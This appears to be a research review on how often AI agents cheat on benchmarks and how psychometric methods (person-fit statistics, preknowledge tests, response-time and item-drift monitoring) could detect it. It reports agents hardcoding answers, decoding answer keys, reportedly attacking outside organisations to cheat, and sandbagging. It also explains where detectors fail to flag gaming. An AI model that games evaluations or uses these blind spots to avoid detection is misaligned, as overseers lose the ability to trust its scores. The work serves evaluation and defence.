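Real differences in gaming rates between developers can be very large. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. These figures can't separate the effect of capability from that of the developer. The tracker also defines gaming broadly. In one of its examples, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using.

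Comparing models from one company removes some of this variation. In Roth and colleagues' main benchmark, GPT-5.4 won more games without hacking than GPT-5.4-mini (52% against 48%) and hacked in slightly fewer runs (8.5% against 10%). But most of the difference in hacking came from one type of exploit, with only about 25 runs per model, so it could easily be due to chance.

The prompt also affects how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so some of those increases may be due to chance. Prompts can also change how models compare. In Zhong and colleagues'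 tests on contest problems, GPT-5 and o3 behaved similarly under loose prompts but very differently under the strictest one.

The cheating rate in Kouremetis also depends heavily on the denominator. With the original prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs and 37.1% of passes. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and in 3.4% of successful runs.

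Reasoning effort also differs between studies, and it can vary within a single study. Gabor and colleagues ran OpenAI's reasoning models at high effort, except for GPT-5.5, which ran at medium. They gave Claude reasoning models up to 32,000 thinking tokens, except for Opus 4.7, which ran at medium effort. The newest model from each company therefore ran on a different setting from its predecessors. In Cursor's tests, GPT-5.5 gained more from an open harness when it ran at higher effort. If effort affects Claude models in the same way on contest problems, part of the decline on EvilGenie could come from the change in setting.

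Detectors may also miss more gaming by stronger models. In runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had flagged, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. The difference was material, but the flags at first looked like errors to peralice, who read the runs. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss gaming. Among models whose reasoning Thaman could see, 28% of exploits came without an explicit rationale. If stronger models hide exploits better, a study could report a flat or falling rate while the true rate rises.

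Most studies also cover too few models to establish a trend. In Thaman's results, the correlation between success and exploitation is 0.26 across 13 models, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.34 to 0.71. Even this interval assumes the models are independent, although several come from the same company. In Roth and colleagues' results, the correlation between a model's hack rate and its win rate in games without a hack is about 0.33 across 12 models. It falls to 0.08 without the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B.

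### Can comparisons between models show an effect of scale?

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*. They decline to infer any general effect of scale from differences in reward-hacking rates between models, partly because such comparisons don't separate scale from training, architecture, prompt or choice of tasks.

Their other objection is that "reward hacking" covers several mechanisms, which researchers should not pool into one rate. A model may exploit a learned reward model, write code to fit visible tests, interfere with the software that runs them, or neglect unmeasured aspects of quality. Roth and colleagues' results support this. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs but tried to rewrite them in only 5.7%. Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden solutions in 56% of runs and never tampered with its opponent's instructions.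 Either model could therefore appear to cheat more, depending on the mix of exploits in a benchmark.

Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to report what unit they counted, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how they identified exploits, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. The number of independent runs is easy to overstate. In ten-game Wordle sessions where models remembered earlier games, Roth and colleagues found that a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Ten games in one session therefore provide much less evidence than ten separate runs.

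Scale may still have an effect, but this argument means we can't conclude from cross-model rates whether it does. The argument applies less to controlled experiments, such as the size comparison by Beigi and colleagues, though their models were small by current standards.

In a September 2026 assessment for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research organisation, Rogero separates how sophisticated gaming is from how often it happens. The evidence of growing sophistication includes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find and decode the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on assigned tests.

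These are selected incidents, and older systems rarely had the internet access needed for anything similar. Still, a few cases can show that models can now carry out an exploit that earlier ones could not. Ulurmak and Kurban's objections apply much more strongly to claims about frequency, because those claims need a rate with a known denominator.

Rogero calls the results on frequency mixed, citing conflicting trends from Cursor, ImpossibleBench and SpecBench, among others. SpecBench is the weakest evidence of the three because the gap it measures also includes failures that involve no cheating. EvilGenie, which Rogero cites only as an example of how models cheat, is better evidence of a decline, though only for one company's models.

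Rogero also concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests. This conclusion and the mixed results on capability can both be true, because total cheating can grow even if stronger models are no more inclined to cheat on a given task. Developers now give agents longer tasks and more tools, so honest attempts fail more often and there are more exploits to find.

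## Can person-fit statistics flag a gamed result?

The audits described so far needed transcripts, hidden tests or a second run in a sealed harness. Person-fit statistics need only the response matrix, which most benchmarks already produce. But they can detect gaming only if the gaming makes a model's pattern of answers less probable for a model of its ability.

The simplest person-fit statistic is the number of Guttman errors, which are pairs of items in which the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. In the six-item example at the start, Ada passed the three easiest items and has no errors. Cy failed Q3 but passed Q4, which is one error. Bo failed Q1, Q2 and Q4 and passed Q3, Q5 and Q6. Q1 and Q2 each form an error with all three passed items, and Q4 forms one with Q5 and one with Q6, so Bo has eight. Someone who passes x of n items can have at most x(n − x) errors,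 which is nine here.

Bo's row was exp(8) times less likely than Ada's, and 8 is the number of Guttman errors. The exponent equals the error count because the difficulties in the example were one unit apart and every item had a discrimination of 1, so each error made the row exp(1), or about 2.7, times less likely. On a real test the gaps vary, but the count treats every error alike, whether the failed item was slightly or much easier than the passed one. *Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics*, a course paper comparing several of these measures, notes this drawback and adds that analysts have no agreed cutoff for the count.

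### The lz statistic

Drasgow, Levine and Williams proposed a statistic in 1985 that takes the size of each surprise into account. It is called lz, and it starts from the log-likelihood of the answers, which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole row:

l = Σ [x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)]

Here x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability of success that the IRT model predicts for that item. A long test has a lower l than a short one even if nobody cheats, so the raw value means little. The statistic therefore subtracts the value expected from an honest test-taker of the same ability and divides by the standard deviation:

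lz = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

E(l) = Σ [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Var(l) = Σ p(1 − p) [ln(p / (1 − p))]²

An lz near zero is typical, and a large negative value means the row of responses is less likely than the test model predicts. If lz followed a standard normal distribution, a cutoff of about −1.65 would flag 5% of honest test-takers.

If a test-taker of known ability has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on five items, the expected log-likelihood of their responses is −2.34, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

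| Items passed | Probability of the row | l | lz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three easiest | 0.26 | −1.35 | +0.8 |
| Three hardest | 0.0002 | −8.52 | −5.1 |
| All five | 0.007 | −4.93 | −2.1 |

The first two rows have the same raw score. The middle item makes no difference to lz, since a pass and a fail are equally likely. The whole difference in lz between the two rows comes from two failures on easy items and two passes on hard ones.

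The perfect row looks suspicious only because the calculation treats ability as known. If the analyst has only these five answers, five passes suggest a much more able test-taker. On a scale where the original test-taker has an ability of 0 and every item has a discrimination of 1, an ability of 3 raises the success probabilities to 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.83 and 0.69. The lz of the same perfect row is then +0.7.

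### When ability is estimated from the same answers

Analysts usually have to estimate ability from the test they are checking, which causes two separate problems.

One is that the cutoff becomes wrong. The usual method picks the ability that makes the observed row as likely as possible, so the estimate absorbs some of the row's oddness. Among honest test-takers, lz then varies less than a standard normal variable should, and the −1.65 cutoff flags fewer than 5% of them. Snijders worked out a correction in 2001. Write w for ln(p / (1 − p)), the weight that lz gives to an item. For the two-parameter model with maximum-likelihood estimates, the correction replaces w in the variance with

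w − ca, where c = Σ a p(1 − p) w / Σ a² p(1 − p)

and a is the item's discrimination. This removes the part of the variation that the ability estimate has already absorbed. As Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly explain in *Efficient corrections for standardized person fit statistics*, lz also departs from the normal distribution because real tests have a finite number of items. Depending on the test, an uncorrected analysis can flag too many honest people or catch too few cheats, and newer corrections address both causes.

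Cheating also inflates the ability estimate itself, and correcting the variance doesn't undo this. Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007) measured the effects of cheating in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, using simulated answers to a 121-item test. They changed a random subset of each test-taker's answers to correct ones and chose a cutoff that would flag 5% of honest test-takers when the true ability was known.

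When the items ranged from very easy to very hard, lz worked well for weak test-takers but much less well for average ones. At an ability of −2.5, with 18 answers changed, it caught 95% using the true ability and 88% using the estimated ability. At an ability of 0, it caught 21% using the true ability and 28% using the estimate. The estimate did slightly better there because an inflated estimate makes ordinary failures on easy items look odd.

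On easy tests, lz could flag cheaters less often than honest test-takers. Armstrong and colleagues found this for test-takers with an ability of −1 when they used only items with difficulties between −2.7 and −1. Even when lz was calculated from true ability, the share of these cheaters it caught fell from 0.9% with 18 changed answers to 0.07% with 36.

This is because turning a failure into a pass changes l by ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. Cheating on an item that the test-taker would probably have passed therefore makes the row look more normal. On a still easier test, Armstrong and colleagues caught some cheaters by looking for values of lz that were too high. With 36 changed answers and a known ability of −2, 64% of cheaters were above the upper 5% cutoff. An evaluator who used this method on AI models would flag them for failing too few easy tasks.

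### Which statistic works best?

Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics in 2003, using simulated tests of 17, 33 and 65 items. The aberrant test-takers included cheaters, lucky guessers, careless people, people who answered at random and "creative" test-takers who misread easy questions. They made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the group.

A statistic called HT did best in the comparison. It needs no IRT model. It measures how well one person's row of answers agrees with everyone else's by adding up the covariances between them and dividing by the largest possible total. In *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, Linacre says HT is close to zero for random answers and somewhat positive for ordinary ones. Karabatsos recommended a cutoff of 0.22, but Linacre suggests analysts may need to simulate a new one for each dataset. The next best statistics also used only the observed answers and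 the share of people who passed each item.

Later work qualified this ranking. *Adjusted Rasch person fit statistics* reports that HT substantially outperformed four IRT-based statistics on tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10. *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?* (Sinharay, 2017) revisited the original simulations. On real test data, neither HT nor a leading model-based statistic has proved clearly better.

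More important for AI evaluations, *Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics* notes that Karabatsos's detection rates were higher when 5% or 10% of the group was aberrant than when 25% or 50% was. Test-takers who cheat on hard items make those items look easier, so each cheater's response pattern looks less unusual. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* proposes re-estimating ability in repeated rounds to reduce this distortion, but any such method needs enough honest answers to start from. All five models in AISI's audit cheated in some of their runs, and if most models exploit the same tasks, those tasks will look easy in the response matrix.

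The course paper also includes a simulation that resembles selective gaming. In it, 500 test-takers took a 50-item test, and 50 of the weaker ones received correct answers to the ten hardest items. With a cutoff of −2, lz flagged 80% of these cheats and 1.6% of the other test-takers. The modified caution index, one of Karabatsos's better performers, flagged 86% of the cheats but also 7.8% of the others. The cheats whom every statistic missed had the highest estimated abilities.

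### A direct test on language models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied lz to language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark. The "correct" answer is the one the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal of a harmful request, so "ability" here means a tendency to refuse.

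The researchers wanted to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms or otherwise distorts its answers because it recognises that it is being tested. They induced it by telling a model in the system prompt that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item. In others it applied only to the kind of harm the model usually handled worst, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

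They ran this test on 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The cutoff was the 10th percentile of lz among 171 models that had not received the prompt, so the false-positive rate was 10% by construction. They had no normal answers from the suspect model for comparison.

| Where the model was more cautious | Runs flagged by lz |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
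| Items with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure is about 75% to 97%. Selective caution probably stood out because it made a model refuse requests it would normally accept while still accepting others that should have been easier to refuse. Caution on every item mostly looked like the behaviour of a stricter model. The 35% figure combines three phrasings of the instruction that gave very different results. lz flagged 7 of 10 uniform runs when the prompt offered an incentive, but only 4 of 21 (19%) under the other two phrasings, which is hard to distinguish from the 10% of ordinary models that the cutoff flags.

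Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took their cutoff, −0.87, from real models, so they did not have to assume that the statistic follows a standard normal distribution. The 10th percentile of that distribution is −1.28, and an auditor who used it as the cutoff would have flagged fewer models of both kinds.

#### Ability shifts and response fingerprints

To catch uniform sandbagging, the researchers compared a model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units on the logit scale, where a difference in ability is a difference in the log-odds of success. Selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including every one that lz had missed under the two prompts without an incentive. Together, lz and the comparison caught 94% to 97% of runs in each group. But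 a run counts as caught if either check flags it, so their combined false-positive rate is at least 10% and probably higher.

A third check, the response fingerprint, is meant to detect when a company that offers a model through an online service has replaced it with another of similar ability without changing the name. The researchers compared the service's answers on 500 chosen items with stored answers from known models, and the closest match correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. In 41 pairs of models that a 40-item ability test could not separate, the two models still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items.

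A fingerprint needs a baseline because a model doesn't always repeat its answers. Repeated runs of the same model differed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where the automatic grader was more sensitive to small differences in wording. The method can also show that a service has changed. One service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with about 2% expected from repeated collection alone.

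These experiments didn't test inflated capability scores. The extra caution did raise the models' safety scores, as gaming would, but a model can refuse any request, while a coding model can game only the tasks where it can find an exploit. Its gaming may therefore be much more uneven across tasks. The researchers also used prompts to produce the extra caution, and they warn that their experiments don't show whether the methods would catch a model trained to evade them.

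### What gaming would do to a row

An invented benchmark has 20 easy and 20 hard tasks, with difficulties of −2.2 and 2.2 and a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of 0 has about a 90% chance of passing each easy task and a 10% chance of passing each hard one. Without exploits, Model A, which is typical of that ability, passes 18 easy tasks and 2 hard ones, while Model B, which is slightly better, passes all 20 easy tasks. Both models then exploit the same six hard tasks.

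| | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Estimated ability | lz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 18 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A, exploiting six tasks | 18 | 8 | 1.5 | −2.2 |
| B, honest | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.3 |
| B, exploiting six tasks | 20 | 8 | 1.9 | +0.6 |

Both models cheated equally, but only A has a suspicious lz. A model with A's inflated ability estimate would be expected to fail about 0.5 of the 20 easy tasks, and A failed two. Snijders's correction only changes A's lz from −2.2 to −2.3, because it adjusts the variance but not the inflated ability estimate. B's results look like those of a more capable model. Person-fit statistics therefore flag A because of its genuine failures on easy tasks, and a model without such failures can exploit hard tasks without being flagged.

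Real hard tasks vary in difficulty, which gives the method more chances to detect gaming. If B exploited the six hardest tasks and failed some that were a little easier, it would commit Guttman errors among the hard tasks. But this requires exploits to be available on tasks harder than some the model fails. Gaming that follows the order of difficulty produces no Guttman errors. If a model exploits every task it would otherwise fail, its row is all 1s, which fits a sufficiently high ability, as the five-item example showed.

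The evidence on gaming suggests that these blind spots matter. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have looked up many fixes it could have worked out itself, and passing such tasks makes the model's row of results look more normal. Codex hardcoded answers on only one of EvilGenie's 145 unambiguous problems, and a single unexpected pass would barely change lz on a test of that length.

Person-fit statistics should work best for a fairly weak model that exploits a moderate number of hard tasks and still fails easy ones. If capability makes gaming more common, the method loses power on the more capable models, where evaluators need it most. It could also distort comparisons between models, because a weak model and a strong one that cheat equally often would be flagged at different rates.

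#### Checking single answers

An evaluator can also check individual results instead of scoring the whole row. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, fitted an IRT model to the answers of 18 language models and looked for results that departed from its predictions. To test this, they planted contaminated results, in which weak models passed hard items, and compared them with predictions from a fit to the clean data. For benchmark questions with right and wrong answers, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.995. This area is the probability that a planted result looks more anomalous than a genuine one, so chance would give 0.5.

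A weak model passing a hard item is the easiest case to detect, though, and evaluators who suspect a benchmark has been gamed rarely have clean data to calibrate on. If the calibration data include the suspect answers, those answers affect the estimates of item difficulty as well as the estimate of the model's ability.

#### Using ability from another test

Armstrong and colleagues point out that an analyst may know a test-taker's ability from elsewhere. An AI evaluator could estimate it from private tasks or a sealed harness. Using an outside estimate changes the lz of the perfect row in the five-item example from +0.7 to −2.1. It would also flag model B, whose 8 passes on hard tasks are far more than a model with an ability of 0.5 should get.

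An evaluator who has a trusted estimate, however, may hardly need person-fit. Cursor found the inflation by comparing two scores, much as the ability-shift check compares two estimates. Person-fit could still help by locating the unexpected passes so that someone can read those transcripts first. A historical estimate is a poorer baseline for capability than for a model's tendency to refuse, because a new model is supposed to be more capable than the old one.

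### Honest models with odd rows

A statistic that flags unlikely rows will also flag models that didn't game the test but whose skills don't fit its assumptions. At the 10% rate that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose, it flags 17 of 171 ordinary models. Language models are likely to trigger more of these false flags than people do.

A testing agency can calibrate its items on thousands of candidates, but *DualEval* had only 18 models. Even 192 models is a small sample when an analyst must estimate a difficulty and a discrimination for every item. If an item happens to perfectly separate the stronger models in the sample from the weaker ones, its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

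Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their set of models in half and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked them in the other. On HarmBench these items kept only 38% of their discrimination, and on another benchmark 28%. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones raised the figures to 76% and 68%. An exaggerated discrimination pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, so an ordinary failure can look almost impossible and lower lz.

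The cutoff is uncertain too. The 10th percentile is estimated from the 17 oddest of the 171 models, and a cutoff with a 1% false-positive rate would depend on only one or two. Many of the models also come from the same families, so they provide less information than 171 unrelated test-takers would. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, selected their 114 models so that no two had answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more.

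*Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* reports simulations in which fitting the wrong kind of IRT model greatly inflated the false-positive rate at some levels of ability, and this did not always show in the overall rate. The two-parameter model may be the wrong kind for HarmBench. Of the eight safety benchmarks, HarmBench was the only one on which a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum probability of success for each item, fitted better by one common criterion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the two-parameter model anyway. Their cutoff guarantees a false-positive rate of 10% over all the AI models, but the rate could be higher among the strictest or most permissive.

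The lz statistic assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three to describe results across the eight safety benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and one related to context-dependent harm. Together, the three explained 77% of the variation between models, while a single ability explained 47%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on one kind of benchmark predicted a low score on another. If an analyst treated all eight benchmarks as one test, a consistently strict model could look aberrant. The sandbagging test avoided this problem by using a single benchmark.

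A coding benchmark may have the same problem if its tasks cover several programming languages or both debugging and design. An analyst can estimate a separate ability for each kind of task, but each estimate then uses fewer items.

**Uneven skills.** Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested 71 language models on medical questions from 11 topics and fitted an IRT model to each topic. Even the top models' abilities varied by topic. GPT-5 led in eight topics, but Kimi K2, 12th overall, beat GPT-5 by almost one standard deviation on communication with patients (2.04 against 1.05). Kimi K2's ability on the lungs and kidneys was only 0.58. If an analysis assumed a single ability, such a model would fail items that look easy for it and pass others that look hard.

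Some models did better on harder items than on easier ones, even after Luo and colleagues grouped the items by difficulty. A 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama passed 9.6% of the easy items and 13.7% of the medium ones. Codex-mini, a much stronger model, passed 88.5% of the extremely easy items and 98.1% of the next group. Four of the 15 weakest models showed this kind of pattern. Luo and colleagues suggest that these models respond to familiar wording more than to real difficulty, though they leave the cause open. They also marked answers wrong if they weren't in the required format, which may account for some of the failures. Person-fit statistics flag this pattern of failing easier items while passing harder ones, though Luo and colleagues don't allege that any of the models cheated.

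Land and Bikel saw milder unevenness on seven benchmarks. Reward models did better than their own average at comparing answers by preference and worse on factual questions. The departures were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of model ability, and Land and Bikel attribute them to specialisation.

If the official answer to an item is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models agreed with the official answer less often than weaker ones did. GPT-5.4, judging from the answers of several strong models, found that 95% of the 200 items with the clearest signs of this pattern were mislabelled. Such items can produce Guttman errors for an honest expert, so an analyst should check for wrong answer keys before treating a strong model's unexpected failures as suspicious.

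Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also expose a model that ordinary person-fit statistics would miss. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the mislabelled answers that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for other reward models. A more skilled model should agree with fewer wrong answers. The model may have seen the benchmarks' data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to benchmarks of this kind. Land and Bikel conclude that it's impossible to tell which from the responses alone.

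## How do testing agencies find leaked questions and the people who saw them?

Person-fit statistics failed to flag model B in the invented benchmark because the estimate of B's ability included the tasks it had gamed. A testing agency that knows which questions have leaked can avoid this problem by estimating a candidate's ability from the other questions, then checking whether the candidate does much better on the leaked ones.

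Item preknowledge means having seen a test's questions or answers before taking it. A compromised item is one whose content or answer has leaked to some test-takers. Agencies want to find both the people with preknowledge and the compromised items. They can use known compromised items to look for people who benefited, and use the results of people known to have benefited to look for items those people found suspiciously easy. Often an agency starts with a partial list of compromised items and no list of people.

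### Comparing leaked and secure items

Suppose a test has 30 leaked items and 30 secure ones of equal difficulty. A candidate answers 27 of the leaked items correctly but only 12 of the secure ones, which makes 65% overall. If the candidate's real chance of success were the same on both sets, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/30 + 1/30)), or 0.123. The actual difference is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so

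z = 0.5 / 0.123 ≈ 4.1

An honest candidate would get a z this large about once in 40,000 tests. But lz, calculated from the same answers, is exactly zero because all 60 items are equally difficult, so any row with 39 correct answers is as probable as any other.

Real items vary in difficulty, so analysts compare abilities instead of success rates. Sinharay (2019), in *Documentation for the ScoreDiff R Function*, gives the formulas. The analyst estimates the candidate's ability three times: from the secure items (θ₁), from the suspect items (θ₂) and from all the items (θ). The Wald statistic divides the difference in ability by its standard error:

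Z = (θ₂ − θ₁) / √(V₁ + V₂)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better two abilities explain the answers than one does:

Λ = 2[l(θ₁) + l(θ₂) − l(θ)]

Each l is the log-likelihood of the answers that went into that estimate. Λ is large whenever the two ability estimates differ, even if the candidate did better on the secure items. *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test* (Sinharay, 2017) therefore used a signed version, which is √Λ if the candidate did better on the suspect items and −√Λ otherwise. For honest candidates on a long test, this signed version roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a cutoff of 1.64 flags about 5% of them.

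In the example, if every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the candidate's ability is 2.2 on the leaked items and −0.4 on the secure ones. The Wald statistic is 3.6 and the signed likelihood ratio is 4.2.

A wide gap in ability can be weak evidence. One simulated candidate in Sinharay's documentation had an ability of 2.57 on the suspect items and 1.46 on the rest, but a signed likelihood ratio of only 1.47. Very able candidates pass most items, so their few failures don't measure their ability precisely. The comparison therefore loses power at the top of the ability scale, as lz does.

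An agency can also prepare for this comparison. *Detecting Suspect Examinees An Application of Differential Person Functioning Analysis* (2017), a testing firm's paper, describes adding secure questions to an exam and flagging people who do well only on the regular ones.

### The deterministic, gated model

Shu, Henson and Luecht (2013), in *Using Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model to Detect Test Cheating*, built the same comparison into a single model. It gives each candidate a true ability, θt, and a cheating ability, θc. The analyst marks each item as exposed (G = 1) or not (G = 0), and the model estimates whether each candidate is a cheater (T = 1) or not (T = 0). The ability that determines the answer is

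θc if T = 1 and G = 1; otherwise θt

The chance of success then follows the Rasch model, the two-parameter model with every discrimination set to 1. A cheater with a true ability of 0 and a cheating ability of 2 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a secure item of difficulty 1 and a 73% chance on an exposed item of the same difficulty.

Nobody observes T, θt or θc, so a computer draws thousands of sets of values that fit the answers. The estimated probability that a candidate cheated is the share of draws in which their cheating ability exceeds their true ability. The analyst flags anyone above a cutoff, such as 90%. A candidate who saw the leaked items but gained nothing from them counts as honest. Shu (2010), who introduced the model in the dissertation *Detecting Test Cheating Using a Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model*, defends this choice by arguing that such cheating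 barely distorts the score.

Shu tested the model on simulated exams in which half the items were exposed and most cheaters knew each exposed item. These are the percentages of cheaters it caught:

| Share of candidates who cheat | 80 items, large gain (%) | 80 items, small gain (%) | 40 items, large gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.9 | 43.4 | 80.6 |
| 35% | 91.9 | 35.8 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 78.4 | 24.8 | 37.3 |

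The false-positive rate stayed below 4% in all nine conditions. As with person-fit statistics, detection got worse as cheating spread.

The model did much worse with fewer candidates and fewer exposed items. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* (Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied it to six anatomy exams at the University of Porto. Each had about 200 students and 100 questions, about 20 of them reused from earlier exams. In simulations of these exams where 5% of students cheated, the model caught 70% of the cheaters with large gains but also flagged 22% of honest students. Because honest students far outnumbered cheaters, only 13% to 15% of the flagged students had cheated.

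The model flagged between 0% and 3.4% of students on the real exams. After adjusting for the error rates in the simulations, Severo and colleagues estimated that 1.2% to 3.7% had preknowledge. These adjusted estimates are doubtful because the simulated error rates for low levels of cheating evidently don't apply to the real exams. If the model had wrongly flagged 22% of honest students on the real exams, as it did in those simulations, it would have flagged far more than 3.4% of the class.

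### Fast correct answers

Computer-based tests record how long each answer takes. Van der Linden's lognormal model, a standard way to analyse these times, treats the logarithm of the time much as IRT treats a right or wrong answer. In the simplified version that Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, use,

ln(time) = time demand of the item − speed of the person + random error

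When a person with preknowledge answers a leaked item, the model subtracts a further constant, γ. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to a licensing exam and estimated γ at 0.62, so preknowledge shortened the typical answer time by 46%. It also multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. The random error had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so honest answer times varied widely.

For example, suppose an honest candidate typically needs 90 seconds for a hard item and has a 20% chance of getting it right. With these estimates, the chance of a correct answer within 30 seconds is about 2% without preknowledge and 11% with it, so such an answer is about five times as likely from someone who has seen the item. On an easy item that takes just as long, which the honest candidate has a 90% chance of getting right, the chances are about 10% and 28%, so a fast correct answer is only about three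 times as likely from someone who has seen it. A fast correct answer is therefore better evidence of preknowledge on a hard item than on an easy one, while a fast wrong answer may just be a guess.

A single answer is weak evidence of whether someone saw a question beforehand, so analysts combine evidence from many items. They must also account for each person's usual speed. In the licensing exam, ability and speed correlated at about 0.41, so a rule that flagged quick candidates would flag many strong ones. *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data* avoids this by comparing each candidate's speed on the leaked items with their speed on the rest, using a signed likelihood ratio and two Bayesian alternatives.

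Searching for fast correct answers turned up few signs of leaked questions in two real licensing programmes. *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* used early candidates' responses to estimate what was normal for each question, then compared later candidates with that estimate. In one exam, 2 of 111 questions may have leaked and 2 of 1,172 candidates showed signs of having seen questions in advance. The other exam, which was adaptive (the computer chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers), showed no signs of leaks. Without independent evidence of who cheated, these low counts could mean either that cheating was rare or that the method missed it.

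### Monitoring items over time

If a question leaks while an agency is still using it, later candidates should answer it correctly more often than earlier ones did. But this also happens if later candidates are more able. The agency therefore compares the number of later candidates who answer correctly with the number that IRT predicts for people of their ability.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from this prediction until they are large enough to act on. After each month, the agency calculates

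S = max(0, previous S + d − k)

where d is how far the number of correct answers exceeded the prediction, in standard deviations. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The agency investigates the item when S exceeds a threshold, h.

Suppose that 100 people a month see an item and IRT predicts 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5. The item leaks, and from then on about 60 people a month answer it correctly, so d averages 2. With k = 1, S usually stays near zero before the leak and grows by about 1 a month afterwards. The choice of threshold has roughly these effects:

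| Threshold (h) | Average delay in detecting the leak | False alarms among 1,000 secure items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 3 or 4 a month |
| 4 | 5 months | 1 every 15 months |

A higher threshold spares the agency dozens of needless investigations a year, but about 200 more people take the leaked item before the alarm.

*Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) uses a change-point model, which assumes that each item's properties stay constant until they change abruptly on an unknown date. Its decision rule balances false alarms against missed changes across the whole pool of items. A change isn't necessarily caused by a leak, since questions about a topic also become easier if schools start teaching it.

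Leaks may also spread gradually as early candidates tell later ones what they saw. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* models such leaks in adaptive tests, where the computer may select some items very often. Agencies can slow the spread by capping the share of test-takers who see each item, for example at 20%.

A drop in an item's difficulty is a weak sign of a leak if few people have seen the item. If 10% of candidates know the answer to an item that half of them would otherwise get right, its success rate only rises from 50% to 55%. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016) simulated such leaks in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* and found two more sensitive signs. The item's discrimination falls, because weak candidates who have seen the item pass it too. Leaked items also show local dependence, which means that answers to them remain correlated after accounting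 for ability, because people who know one leaked answer tend to know the others.

Zimmermann and colleagues combined these two signs with the change in difficulty, and detected all the leaked items when 11 of the 80 items had leaked to 10% of candidates. They also flagged 5% of the secure items, which would be three or four of the other 69.

Response times can reveal a leak that has reached even fewer people. *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise* (2023) combines them with the answers. The test could detect a leak when about 20 people had seen the question in advance, even if the question was easier and separated strong from weak candidates less well.

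### When the list of leaked items is wrong

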